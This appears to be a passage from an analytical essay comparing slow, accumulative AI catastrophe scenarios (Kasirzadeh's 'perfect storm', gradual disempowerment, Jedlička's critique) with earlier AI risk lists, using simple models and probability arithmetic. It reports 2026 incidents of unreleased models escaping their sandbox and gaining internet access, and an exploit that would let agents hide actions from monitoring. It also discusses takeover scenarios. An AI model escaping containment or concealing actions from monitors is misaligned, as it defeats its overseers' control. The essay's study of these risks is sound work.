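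| Damage per year | S settles at | S can't recover from below | Shock that causes collapse |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8 | 90 | 10 | More than 80 |
| 3.2 | 80 | 20 | More than 60 |
| 4.2 | 70 | 30 | More than 40 |
| 4.8 | 60 | 40 | More than 20 |
| Over 5 | Never settles | No safe level | None needed |

As damage rises from 1.8 to 4.8 points a year, institutions lose a third of their function, but the largest shock they can survive shrinks by three quarters. Someone who tracked only their function, S, would therefore underestimate the danger. Kasirzadeh herself puts no numbers on the process and leaves finding the real thresholds to later research.

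### The perfect storm

She sets her main scenario in 2040 and calls it "the perfect storm MISTER", an acronym for manipulation, insecurity, surveillance and the erosion of trust, economic destabilisation, and rights infringement.

By then, personalised propaganda has made rational public debate nearly impossible, and people can't be sure that a message from a friend is real. Criminals use hijacked household devices to attack power grids, and small laboratories use AI to develop deadlier pathogens. Democratic governments watch their citizens almost as closely as dictatorships do, so people censor themselves. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. A basic income has fallen short, partly because companies resisted the taxes needed to fund it. The richest 0.1% control over 70% of the world's wealth. The world economy has split into one bloc led by America and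 another centred on China.

Society still functions at this point. The collapse then goes as follows:

1. An AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents, and billions of people lose electricity.
2. Financial markets, which AI has already destabilised, crash.
3. Protests and riots break out. Years of disinformation have left people too distrustful to cooperate in restoring order.
4. AI systems in health care and communications, whose errors used to be minor, begin to fail under the abnormal conditions.
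5. Governments are too busy with their own crises to organise a global response.
6. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars, and civilisation may collapse for good.

The fourth step resembles the cascade in Part II of Christiano's story, but in his story influence-seeking systems survive the collapse and prevent a recovery. The perfect storm has no such systems, so something else would have to stop the survivors from rebuilding.

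Kasirzadeh considers a version of this objection, that earlier civilisations collapsed without ending humanity's prospects. She replies that today's world is far more interconnected, and points to how quickly COVID-19 disrupted economies and supply chains everywhere. That is a good reason to expect a modern collapse to be global, but not to expect it to be permanent. The world economy was growing again a year after the pandemic disrupted it. The scenario therefore makes a better case for a global catastrophe than for an existential one. Kasirzadeh allows for this reading when she mentions accumulative *catastrophic* risk as a weaker version of her hypothesis.

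### Institutions that break and institutions that drift

The perfect storm and gradual disempowerment are both slow, but they would look very different to someone living through them. The power goes out in the perfect storm, whereas under gradual disempowerment the electricity supply might be more reliable than ever, with more and more of it going to activities that do nothing for people.

This affects how people could detect each danger. For accumulative risks, Kasirzadeh recommends a network of bodies that each monitor one sector and share what they find, much as financial regulators watch for risks to the whole banking system. For superintelligence, she recommends central control modelled on nuclear non-proliferation. A network that counted blackouts, market crashes and cyberattacks could warn of a perfect storm, but it might report steady improvement during gradual disempowerment.

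The remedies can also conflict. A grid operator that lets AI find and repair every fault without engineers makes a collapse less likely, but it also makes people less necessary. Keeping engineers who can run the grid by hand would help against both dangers, but competitors might not pay for them.

*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), an overview of AI risks, uses Kasirzadeh's terms "decisive" and "accumulative" as headings under systemic risks. It doesn't limit accumulative risks to those that end in a collapse, since it includes enfeeblement and the concentration of power, which need not.

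### Slow erosion followed by a coup

Some catastrophes would fit both of Kasirzadeh's types. Suppose that over fifteen years, fakes and surveillance weaken a powerful country's courts, press and political parties, while its army replaces most of its soldiers with machines. Its leader then orders the machines to occupy parliament, uses them to subdue other countries, and keeps power permanently.

In this case harms accumulate gradually and end in a decisive event, but it fits neither definition exactly. It may not be accumulative, because that hypothesis requires a collapse and the dictatorship may be very orderly. Kasirzadeh words the decisive hypothesis in terms of superintelligence, whereas these machines only need to obey orders. If a superintelligence seized power, the case would count as decisive, even if it succeeded only because people had learned to ignore warnings after years of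 disinformation.

It is more useful to ask what would have happened without each cause. The erosion hardly matters if the coup would have succeeded in a healthy democracy too, and the coup hardly matters if some other shock would soon have done the same damage. If the catastrophe needed both, stopping either one would have prevented it, and listing it under a single heading leaves out the remedies for the other cause. Kasirzadeh's division is therefore better for describing causes than for sorting catastrophes. A forecaster who assigned a probability to each type would count this case twice, unless they used an exclusion rule like the one in the 2020 survey.

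### The premise that correction fails

People would have years or decades to respond in the slow scenarios, but no time in a fast takeover. The slow scenarios must therefore also assume that people will not recognise the harm, agree on a remedy and carry it out before the loss becomes permanent. This is a strong assumption, because a single late success might be enough even after many failed attempts at correction.

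One reason to think society would not correct course is that a slow process has no clear moment of failure. Clarke argued that official measures may keep looking good while people lose control. Kasirzadeh adds that separate groups of experts study social, catastrophic and existential risks with different methods. Each harm may look manageable to the people responsible for it, and nobody is responsible for assessing their combined effect.

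Competition is another reason society might not correct course, because a company or country that holds back alone may lose ground to those that don't. Another is that collective action becomes weaker. In the perfect storm scenario, people distrust one another and are afraid to speak. In gradual disempowerment, they can still strike, but a strike achieves little against an employer that doesn't need them.

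These reasons are most persuasive when combined. People are best able to act together at the beginning, when the harm is small and ambiguous, and they may have lost much of that ability by the time the harm is obvious. This is a danger, but it doesn't follow that people will always act too slowly.

### Jedlička's critique

Petr Jedlička, of the Czech Academy of Sciences, thinks societies probably wouldn't let harms accumulate unopposed. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, published in August 2026, he objects that Kasirzadeh's account and the one by Kulveit and colleagues include only positive feedback, which amplifies a change. They leave out negative feedback, which counteracts a change, as a thermostat does when a room gets too warm. In his view, both accounts show society sliding towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition, which is not how societies have usually reacted to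 disruptive technology.

Jedlička bases this on several mechanisms from the social sciences. People respond to what they believe about a technology as well as to its effects. If enough customers believe that a bank will fail, they withdraw their money and it does fail. People also organise to resist new technology. English textile workers known as Luddites smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, and rioters in the 1830s broke threshing machines. More recently, American screenwriters went on strike for rules on AI, and activists have tried to sabotage AI models by corrupting their training data. Jedlička can imagine these conflicts growing into a struggle between "AI-loyalists", whose incomes depend on the industry, and a resistance movement of people who have lost work or autonomy.

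The European Union regulates AI more strictly than the United States, while the Chinese government tightly controls companies and public debate. AI will probably spread at different speeds under these systems, which makes a uniform, worldwide loss of human influence less likely.

Jedlička introduces the *social singularity*, a sudden change in society that people bring about because they expect superhuman AI. This change could happen before such AI exists, and could redirect or stop the AI's development. A forecast of catastrophe can then turn out wrong because it frightens people into preventing the catastrophe.

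In the model above, Jedlička's critique amounts to the claim that people will try harder as the damage mounts. If they double their efforts, so that 0.2 becomes 0.4, a society that suffers 4.8 points of damage a year settles at about 86 instead of 60 and can survive a shock of about 72 points instead of 20. A forecast that holds people's efforts constant for decades could therefore be badly wrong.

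### Resistance that fails

Jedlička overstates how completely the two accounts ignore negative feedback. Kasirzadeh's diagram of accumulative risk uses a zigzag line to represent temporary recoveries, and she describes society's capacity for self-correction as shrinking over time. In her account, citizens resist surveillance, but governments respond with more of it. Kulveit and colleagues, as Jedlička acknowledges, briefly discuss a revolt and expect AI-equipped security forces to contain it. However, neither account gives a good explanation of why resistance would keep failing.

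Jedlička's own examples are part of the explanation. The Luddites resisted fiercely, but the looms spread anyway. He grants that the direct impact of such resistance was often short-lived, and that a failed uprising can strengthen the existing order for decades. In the perfect storm scenario, riots make the collapse worse. A violent conflict over AI could even be the triggering event that Kasirzadeh's hypothesis requires.

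Other mechanisms Jedlička describes would make correction harder. One is *lock-in*, when so much depends on an early choice that people can hardly reverse it. For example, Britain settled a dispute over the width of its railway tracks with an act of parliament in 1846, and once a country has built its network, changing the width means rebuilding it. Another is emotional attachment. He cites a 2026 study by Nozawa and colleagues in which children bonded within days with robots that couldn't speak, and turned to them for security when separated from their mothers. People who grow up with AI companions may not want those companions restricted.

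The best reply to Jedlička is that people correct only the harms they notice and attribute to the right cause. He concedes much of this, noting that some harms become apparent only after a technology is entrenched, as with fossil fuels and climate change. He also warns against *survivorship bias*, the mistake of assuming that societies will escape this trap because they escaped earlier ones. In the model, too, if people notice only half of the damage and halve their repairs, they can repair at most 2.5 points a year, and the society that could live with 3.2 points of damage collapses.

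Kulveit and colleagues recommend ways to prevent disempowerment, and Kasirzadeh recommends ways to monitor accumulating harm, so all of them hope their warnings will change what happens. These gradual accounts can still be correct if people act and prevent the harm, because they describe what would happen if nobody acted. But estimating the probability of catastrophe also requires an estimate of how likely people are to act and to succeed. Jedlička doesn't provide that estimate either, and says future work should specify when each of his mechanisms becomes decisive.

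### The employees' letter and the pauses of 2026

In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The signatories included OpenAI's chief scientist and some of Anthropic's co-founders. The blogger thezvi pointed out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* that they were asking for the ability to slow down later, not for a slowdown now.

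The letter is evidence for both sides. The signatories worried about what could happen once AI automates AI research, so they were reacting to a forecast, as Jedlička would expect. They also wrote that every company and country is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone, which is one of the reasons for expecting correction to fail. People also had a recent incident in mind. Gold (2026), in *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*, noted that the letter came a week after OpenAI disclosed its models' part in the Hugging Face attack.

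OpenAI then paused training twice. In August, it paused frontier training and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its *sandbox*, the closed environment meant to contain it, according to Heath's *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026). In September, it stopped training its most capable models again after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. During this second pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out and fixed the flaws they found, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). It resumed training on 1 October after 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

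These pauses show that a company will stop expensive work when something goes visibly wrong. They also show that having a specific incident makes a problem easier to investigate and fix. OpenAI could say when each problem began and trace it to particular faults. It could also test whether the repairs had worked, because it was clear whether agents had got out. Even so, outsiders found weaknesses that the company had missed. In a separate review earlier in the year, METR and Redwood Research discovered an exploit that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had patched the vulnerabilities affecting its production safeguards, but the two organisations had not verified this.

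A gradual process may never produce an incident of this kind. If courts came to rely too heavily on AI, nobody could say exactly when it happened, and no simple test would show whether they had stopped.

Anthropic's later decision is a partial counterexample. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that on 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would delay *pre-training* its next flagship model by at least six weeks. Pre-training is the long first stage in which a model acquires its basic abilities. Anthropic had decided it first needed stronger safeguards and a better-aligned model, and Amodei said no safety incident had caused the delay. The company moved dozens of engineers from improving capabilities to safety and related tasks. Smaller research projects continued.

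Anthropic's decision shows that a company can hold back before anything goes wrong. But it came after months of publicity about escaped models, and it is hard to know whether Anthropic would have made the same decision without that publicity. The decision also addressed the safety of one future model, and even a perfectly safe model could replace people.

Nothing obliged Anthropic to wait, either. In February 2026 the company had dropped its pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate, and under its new policy it would no longer pause without a significant lead over its competitors. It paused voluntarily nine months later, but it was free to resume if a rival caught up, which is presumably part of why Amodei called for legislation and said voluntary measures were not enough.

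### Government, voters and new laws

For most of 2026, US policy seemed to confirm the premise. In mid-September, *Washington's AI paralysis* (Basu, 2026) described President Trump as having no interest in slowing AI down, and agreement on federal regulation that year as almost unimaginable. CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action* (2026) reported that some House Democrats wanted to postpone a recess until lawmakers had passed safeguards. Later that month, Trump and the heads of several technology companies signed an accord under which internal and external auditors would assess safety. WPXI's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* describes the accord as voluntary and notes that Trump has encouraged the industry to police itself.

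In the November 2026 elections, Democrats won both houses of Congress and took full control of six more state governments, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues' *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026). In one exit poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). Voters also passed more than 40 ballot measures to restrict data centres.

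This is the kind of mobilisation that Jedlička says the gradual accounts leave out, and it started without a disaster in a data centre. A slow change can have visible side effects, such as higher electricity bills, and people will organise against them. But they may correct the side effects without addressing the cause. A company that can't build a data centre in one county can build it in another, or run its models more efficiently, and keep replacing workers. The exit poll is also hard to interpret because it asked about AI and data centres together.

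By early December, Congress had three serious bills on advanced AI. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) explain in *The strongest AI bills yet* that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models, and that none would override stronger state laws. The SAFE AI Act goes furthest. It would let CAISI, the government's centre for testing AI, limit how quickly a company's models gain capabilities and require "meaningful human oversight" of their development, even before anything had gone wrong.

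The act's prospects are uncertain. It had only one Republican sponsor, and most of its measures would take effect 18 months after it passed. Democrats hold at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, well short of the two thirds needed to override a presidential veto. Still, the White House has taken some action. It gave developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors, and Hashim and colleagues say its current approach already requires approval before a company releases an advanced model.

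Much of the new activity still depends on incidents. According to Lau and colleagues, a new group of House members concerned with AI safety plans to act as a rapid-response body when AI systems malfunction, and a business group wants companies to report AI incidents. Neither would detect that society was slowly coming to need people less. The SAFE AI Act's oversight rules come closer to addressing this problem because they would keep people involved in AI research, which is important work, but they don't cover the rest of the economy.

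People also disagree about whether such laws would make a country fall behind its competitors. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese companies are six to seven months behind American ones, and would be thirteen to fourteen months behind if they couldn't learn from American models and methods. If American companies held each new model back for an extra six months, Chinese companies would lose about six months of models to learn from, so the gap might hardly change. Limits on computing power or on automated research would shrink the United States' lead, but probably not eliminate it.

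If this is right, a country would give up less by slowing the most advanced AI than the premise suggests. But the slowdown would do less about the competition that drives gradual disempowerment, because a law firm that automates to keep up with a competitor can use models that are already on sale.

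## What the earlier lists had missed

Christiano wrote in 2019 that none of his concerns were new. Whether the lists of the 2010s had missed them depends on what counts as missing. An idea might have been absent altogether, listed as an entry without its own heading, or published elsewhere, in an essay or a book about the future, but left off the lists.

### Slow catastrophes in print before 2019

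Gradual failure did have an early forerunner with its own heading, though in a list that covered every kind of existential risk. *Existential Risks* (Bostrom, 2002) sorts disasters by how they end. In a "bang", intelligent life from Earth dies out fairly suddenly. In a "crunch", people survive but never develop into a posthuman civilisation, one with abilities far beyond ours. In a "shriek", such a civilisation arises but achieves only a small part of what would have been desirable. In a "whimper", it arises but gradually and irreversibly evolves until the things people value have disappeared or almost disappeared.

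Bostrom explained how competition could lead to a whimper. Minds that run on computers can copy themselves almost instantly, so they could evolve much faster than people. Some would spend part of their resources on unproductive activities they value, which he called hobbies, while others would put everything into growth. If property rights were enforced almost perfectly, the hobbyists would keep what they had, but their share of the total would shrink. Otherwise, they would lose their resources and die out. Kulveit and colleagues made much the same distinction in 2025 between relative and absolute disempowerment. Bostrom left open whether a shrinking share would be a catastrophe by itself, and thought it depended on how much potential was lost.

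He also considered taxing the others to keep the hobbyists competitive, but a society without the tax would eventually outgrow those that had it. The only reliable protection might therefore be a singleton, which in his sense could even be a democratic world government with many independent groups inside it. In *The Future of Human Evolution*, Bostrom (2004) similarly concluded that under certain conditions only a globally coordinated policy would work.

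Bostrom's whimpers contain much of the later argument, but they are set in a distant future. A whimper starts in a posthuman civilisation and may take a very long time, so someone compiling a list of AI risks in 2015 could reasonably leave the problem to later generations. Bostrom warned against doing so, because near-term choices might start a process that nobody could stop. The later stories set the same competitive pressure in this century, among ordinary companies.

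Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) is best known for the scenario in which one system takes over, but it also has a chapter on multipolar worlds. *Superintelligence 17*, a reading group's summary of the chapter's opening, describes a world where cheap substitutes for human workers arrive quickly, regulation is light and property rights are strong. People's wages then fall to around the cost of the substitutes.

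In the same year, Scott Alexander's essay "Meditations on Moloch" described competition that makes everyone sacrifice what they value, although nobody wants the result, and named it after a demon in an Allen Ginsberg poem. Robin Hanson's book *The Age of Em* (2016) described an economy of emulated human brains. Alexander's review of it mentioned an "ascended economy", in which economic activity drifts away from human control until the two are unconnected. Many readers questioned this, rightly in his view, so he expanded on it in *Ascended Economy?*, which he labelled obviously speculative. The essay starts with a maker of electric-car batteries and leads to algorithm-run companies that trade with one another.

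That is an outline of what Critch named the production web five years later. Critch added the steps by which competing firms might create one, and argued that the outcome would be the same if the steps came in a different order or involved different companies.

Kaj Sotala came closest. One reader of Critch's post pointed out, in *Thankfully, there have already been some successes in agent-agnostic thinking about AI*, that Sotala's 2018 chapter described control of society passing to a collective of AIs that trade with one another. It also described a "race to the bottom of human control", in which companies and states give their systems more autonomy to gain an edge. The same reader quoted a 2015 paper in which Sotala and Yampolskiy expected autonomous systems to dominate any broad field with high stakes, opponents and a need to act fast. One of their examples was corporate management, where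 Critch's main version begins.

Sotala built these ideas into a full scenario, "the gradual takeover". In it, companies, governments and individuals hand functions over to narrow AI systems until they depend on them. Upgrades give some of the systems general intelligence, and the systems gradually come to make all the decisions. People know this is risky, but by then they have built much around the systems, which are profitable and good at giving people what they like.

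### Where the newer stories fit

Trying to place the newer stories in the four lists is a fairer test than looking for similar phrases. The table does this for the production web, for gradual disempowerment, and for five features of these stories. "Poor fit" means that a feature fits only if one stretches the list's categories. Several placements are debatable.

| | Yampolskiy | Turchin and Denkenberger | Barrett and Baum | Sotala |
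|---|---|---|---|---|
| The production web | Poor fit: "by mistake" covers each company's system but not the web | Fits: "Ascending non-human economy" | Poor fit: a soft takeoff with several superintelligences | Fits: "the gradual takeover" |
| Gradual disempowerment | No fit: no system need become dangerous | Poor fit: scattered over several entries | No fit | Poor fit: "the gradual takeover" without the AIs turning on people |
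| No responsible agent | Poor fit: "environment" | Fits: a column for interacting agents | No fit: someone builds a seed AI | Fits: many actors hand over functions |
| No decisive event | Poor fit: covers when a system becomes dangerous, not how harm unfolds | Fits if people eventually die out | No fit: the tree requires a decisive advantage and then a catastrophe | Fits: "gradual shift in power" |
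| Harm even from intent-aligned systems | Poor fit: only with a malicious or careless operator | Fits: rational agents in an arms race | No fit: the AI's goals must be unsafe | Poor fit: the AIs stop cooperating at some point |
| Reinforcement between institutions | No fit | Poor fit: separate entries with one link | No fit | Poor fit: one disaster can make the next worse |
| Human consent at each step | Poor fit: "by mistake" | Fits: people who gamble for profit | Poor fit: release would count as failed containment | Fits: release for economic reasons |

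Yampolskiy classified how an AI system becomes dangerous, and Barrett and Baum modelled one type of scenario in detail. Their lists do badly here because both methods are poorly suited to identifying risks from an economy in which every system works as intended.

Turchin and Denkenberger cover gradual decline better than their headings suggest. They describe scenarios in which the human population slowly shrinks, people matter less and human values erode, until people are something like an endangered species in about a century. They compare this to ecology, where a shrinking niche and strong competitors threaten a species more than predators and disease do. For people, the equivalent would be human labour losing its value.

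Turchin and Denkenberger even anticipated part of the idea of structural risk in May 2018, nine months before Zwetsloot and Dafoe proposed the structural perspective. They wrote that when several rational agents together produce a bad result, measures that affect all of society may prevent it, but regulating any single agent won't. But they made little use of this idea. Shortly afterwards they wrote that most accidents have one main contributor, and that most efforts at prevention should concentrate there. They cited the 2018 Uber crash and concluded that the car should be better at recognising pedestrians. Zwetsloot and Dafoe looked at the same crash and asked what pressure had led engineers to switch off the emergency brake.

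The earlier lists also included harm from obedient AI, at least when the person giving the orders is malicious. Yampolskiy's "on purpose" causes cover it, and Turchin and Denkenberger have a column for AI aligned with malevolent people. They also imagine two benevolent AIs going to war over the best way to make people happy. The lists rarely consider harm that happens without war, from systems that serve ordinary owners with ordinary aims.

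This is also where the 2025 argument departs from Sotala's. Each of Sotala's scenarios includes a level of capability at which the AI stops cooperating with people. In an earlier post, Sotala wrote that a gradual shift in power is dangerous because the AI "might not remain docile forever". In gradual disempowerment, people would lose their influence even if the systems stayed docile forever. If Christiano was right that the production web requires misaligned AI, though, the production web does not differ from Sotala's scenarios in this way, and Sotala had already described most of what matters in it.

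Reinforcement between institutions is the feature most nearly absent from the earlier lists. Turchin and Denkenberger have four consecutive entries on an economy that exists without people, robots that replace people, AI-made entertainment as addictive as a drug, and a worldwide surveillance state. These roughly correspond to the economy, culture and state in "Gradual Disempowerment". But the only link between them is that people who live on a basic income and feel useless may turn to the addictive entertainment.

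Turchin and Denkenberger also imagine future ransomware that holds cryptocurrency and pays people to improve the software, which eventually makes people unnecessary. They write that capitalism could in some sense do the same, but that competition law and welfare states limit it. The 2025 paper adds that these limits also depend on people's influence, and that AI may weaken the economy and its limits together. This is a substantive addition, though one of the less tested parts of the paper.

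### Omissions by definition and by arrangement

The lists also left out some outcomes on purpose. Turchin and Denkenberger cite Bostrom's 2002 paper on the wider class of existential risks but say they won't discuss that class. Their narrower definition of catastrophe, like Barrett and Baum's, excludes a world in which people are comfortable but have permanently lost control.

The exclusion affects how Turchin and Denkenberger treat borderline cases. They discuss an AI that takes over but ignores people and leaves them much as they are today. They grant that this may not look like extinction at first, but they mostly consider how it could lead to extinction, for instance if the AI built a structure around the Sun that shaded the Earth, or stopped people from using AI against other dangers. Kulveit and colleagues would already count the loss of control as the catastrophe.

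Other ideas ended up low in the lists because of how the authors organized the lists. Bostrom sorted disasters by how they ended, so a slow ending got its own heading, and a badly programmed superintelligence could appear under both bangs and shrieks. Turchin and Denkenberger sorted mainly by the AI's power, so they put an automated economy, which doesn't need very powerful AI, beside computer viruses and drone swarms. That placement doesn't show how likely they thought the scenario was.

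The earlier lists also covered situations with several AIs. One of Turchin and Denkenberger's main headings, "AI wars and risks from soft AI takeoff", includes AIs that fight each other, or that divide up the world and may fight later. None of their main headings covers AIs that cooperate with each other while people lose out, as in the production web. The standard takeover scenario also had critics in this circle. In *Disjunctive AI scenarios* (2017), Sotala examined Magnus Vinding's case against a single AI racing ahead of everyone else, and noted that Hanson and J. Storrs Hall had made similar arguments before.

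Bostrom wrote in 2002 that he suspected people overestimate the likelihood of scenarios that would make a good film, because films and novels have made them familiar. This "good-story bias" might be one reason why slow routes received less attention than they deserved. An AI that breaks out of a laboratory makes a better film than a century in which humans gradually lose influence. The bias is a reason to examine dull scenarios more closely, but it doesn't show how likely any of them is. Some newer scenarios, such as Critch's flash economy, would also make good films.

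### How much probability a new route adds

Sotala argued that people can't control AI by blocking one route to catastrophe, because they have to deal with all of them. A longer list may then look like a higher risk. For routes with probabilities p₁ to pₙ, the chance that at least one occurs lies between two limits:

max(p₁, …, pₙ) ≤ P(at least one) ≤ p₁ + … + pₙ

The upper limit applies when no two routes can occur together. Bostrom described one method of estimating humanity's chances by adding up the probabilities of the various disasters and subtracting the total from one. This gives the right answer only if each possible disaster counts once, and it exaggerates the risk when routes overlap.

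Take three routes with a 5% chance each:

| How the routes are related | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|
| No two can occur together | 15% |
| They are independent | 14.3% |
| All need a condition with a 10% chance; if it holds, each has an independent 50% chance | 8.75% |
| They always occur together | 5% |

The third row is probably the most realistic kind of case, although its numbers are invented. The condition might be that AI becomes able to do nearly all the work that people do. Adding more routes that need this condition can never raise the total above 10%, so a longer list of them helps the disjunctive argument only up to that limit.

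Overlap is especially likely here because slow erosion can lead to a takeover. Suppose a forecaster gives takeover a 10% chance, then reads about gradual disempowerment and gives it 8%. If three quarters of those cases end in a takeover she had already counted, her total rises to 12%, not 18%. An exclusion rule like the 2020 survey's would prevent the double counting.

But her 10% may have covered only an AI that escapes from a laboratory and quickly overpowers everyone. In that case, she hadn't counted takeovers that follow decades of growing dependence, and 18% is right. How much probability the same story adds therefore depends on what the old estimate included. Readers can't tell this from the lists, because a heading such as "soft takeoff" doesn't show which histories a forecaster had in mind.

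How much the newer stories should change a reader's mind also depends on why the reader doubted the older one. Gradual disempowerment could happen without AI suddenly jumping ahead of everyone or trying to seize power, so a reader who thought AI would never do one of these things has a reason to take it seriously. But the newer stories depend even more than the older one on AI replacing most human work, so they give no such reason to a reader who doubts that this will ever happen. A single system might seize power while most people still had jobs, but people who still do most of the work keep much of the influence they would lose under gradual disempowerment.

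### Different remedies

Even a route that adds nothing to the overall probability may deserve its own heading if it requires a different response. If a takeover is possible only after years of erosion, for example, people can start countering the erosion long before there is a dangerous system to contain.

In a less obvious case, the three 5% routes always occur together and any one of them is enough for a catastrophe. Blocking one or even two routes then leaves the risk at 5%. If the routes were independent, blocking one would reduce the risk from 14.3% to 9.75%. Overlap therefore makes the total risk lower than the sum of the probabilities, but it is a poor reason to take a route off the list, because blocking only the others may achieve nothing.

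All this assumes that the remedies differ, and they largely do. Testing a model before release and keeping it contained can stop a system that would otherwise escape, but these measures do little about thousands of law-abiding companies that replace their staff with models that passed the tests. Turchin and Denkenberger had already said that the remedy for interacting agents must come from society as a whole.

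A plan to prevent either takeover or destructive competition could make the other danger worse, which is hard to notice with a list that contains only one of them. Bostrom thought that only a singleton might be able to stop competition from slowly destroying what people value. Yet his shrieks include a permanent, intolerant world government, and the standard takeover story also ends with a single power that nobody can challenge. People who worry only about competition therefore have reason to want an authority strong enough to restrain everyone, while those who worry only about takeover have reason to keep any one actor from becoming dominant.
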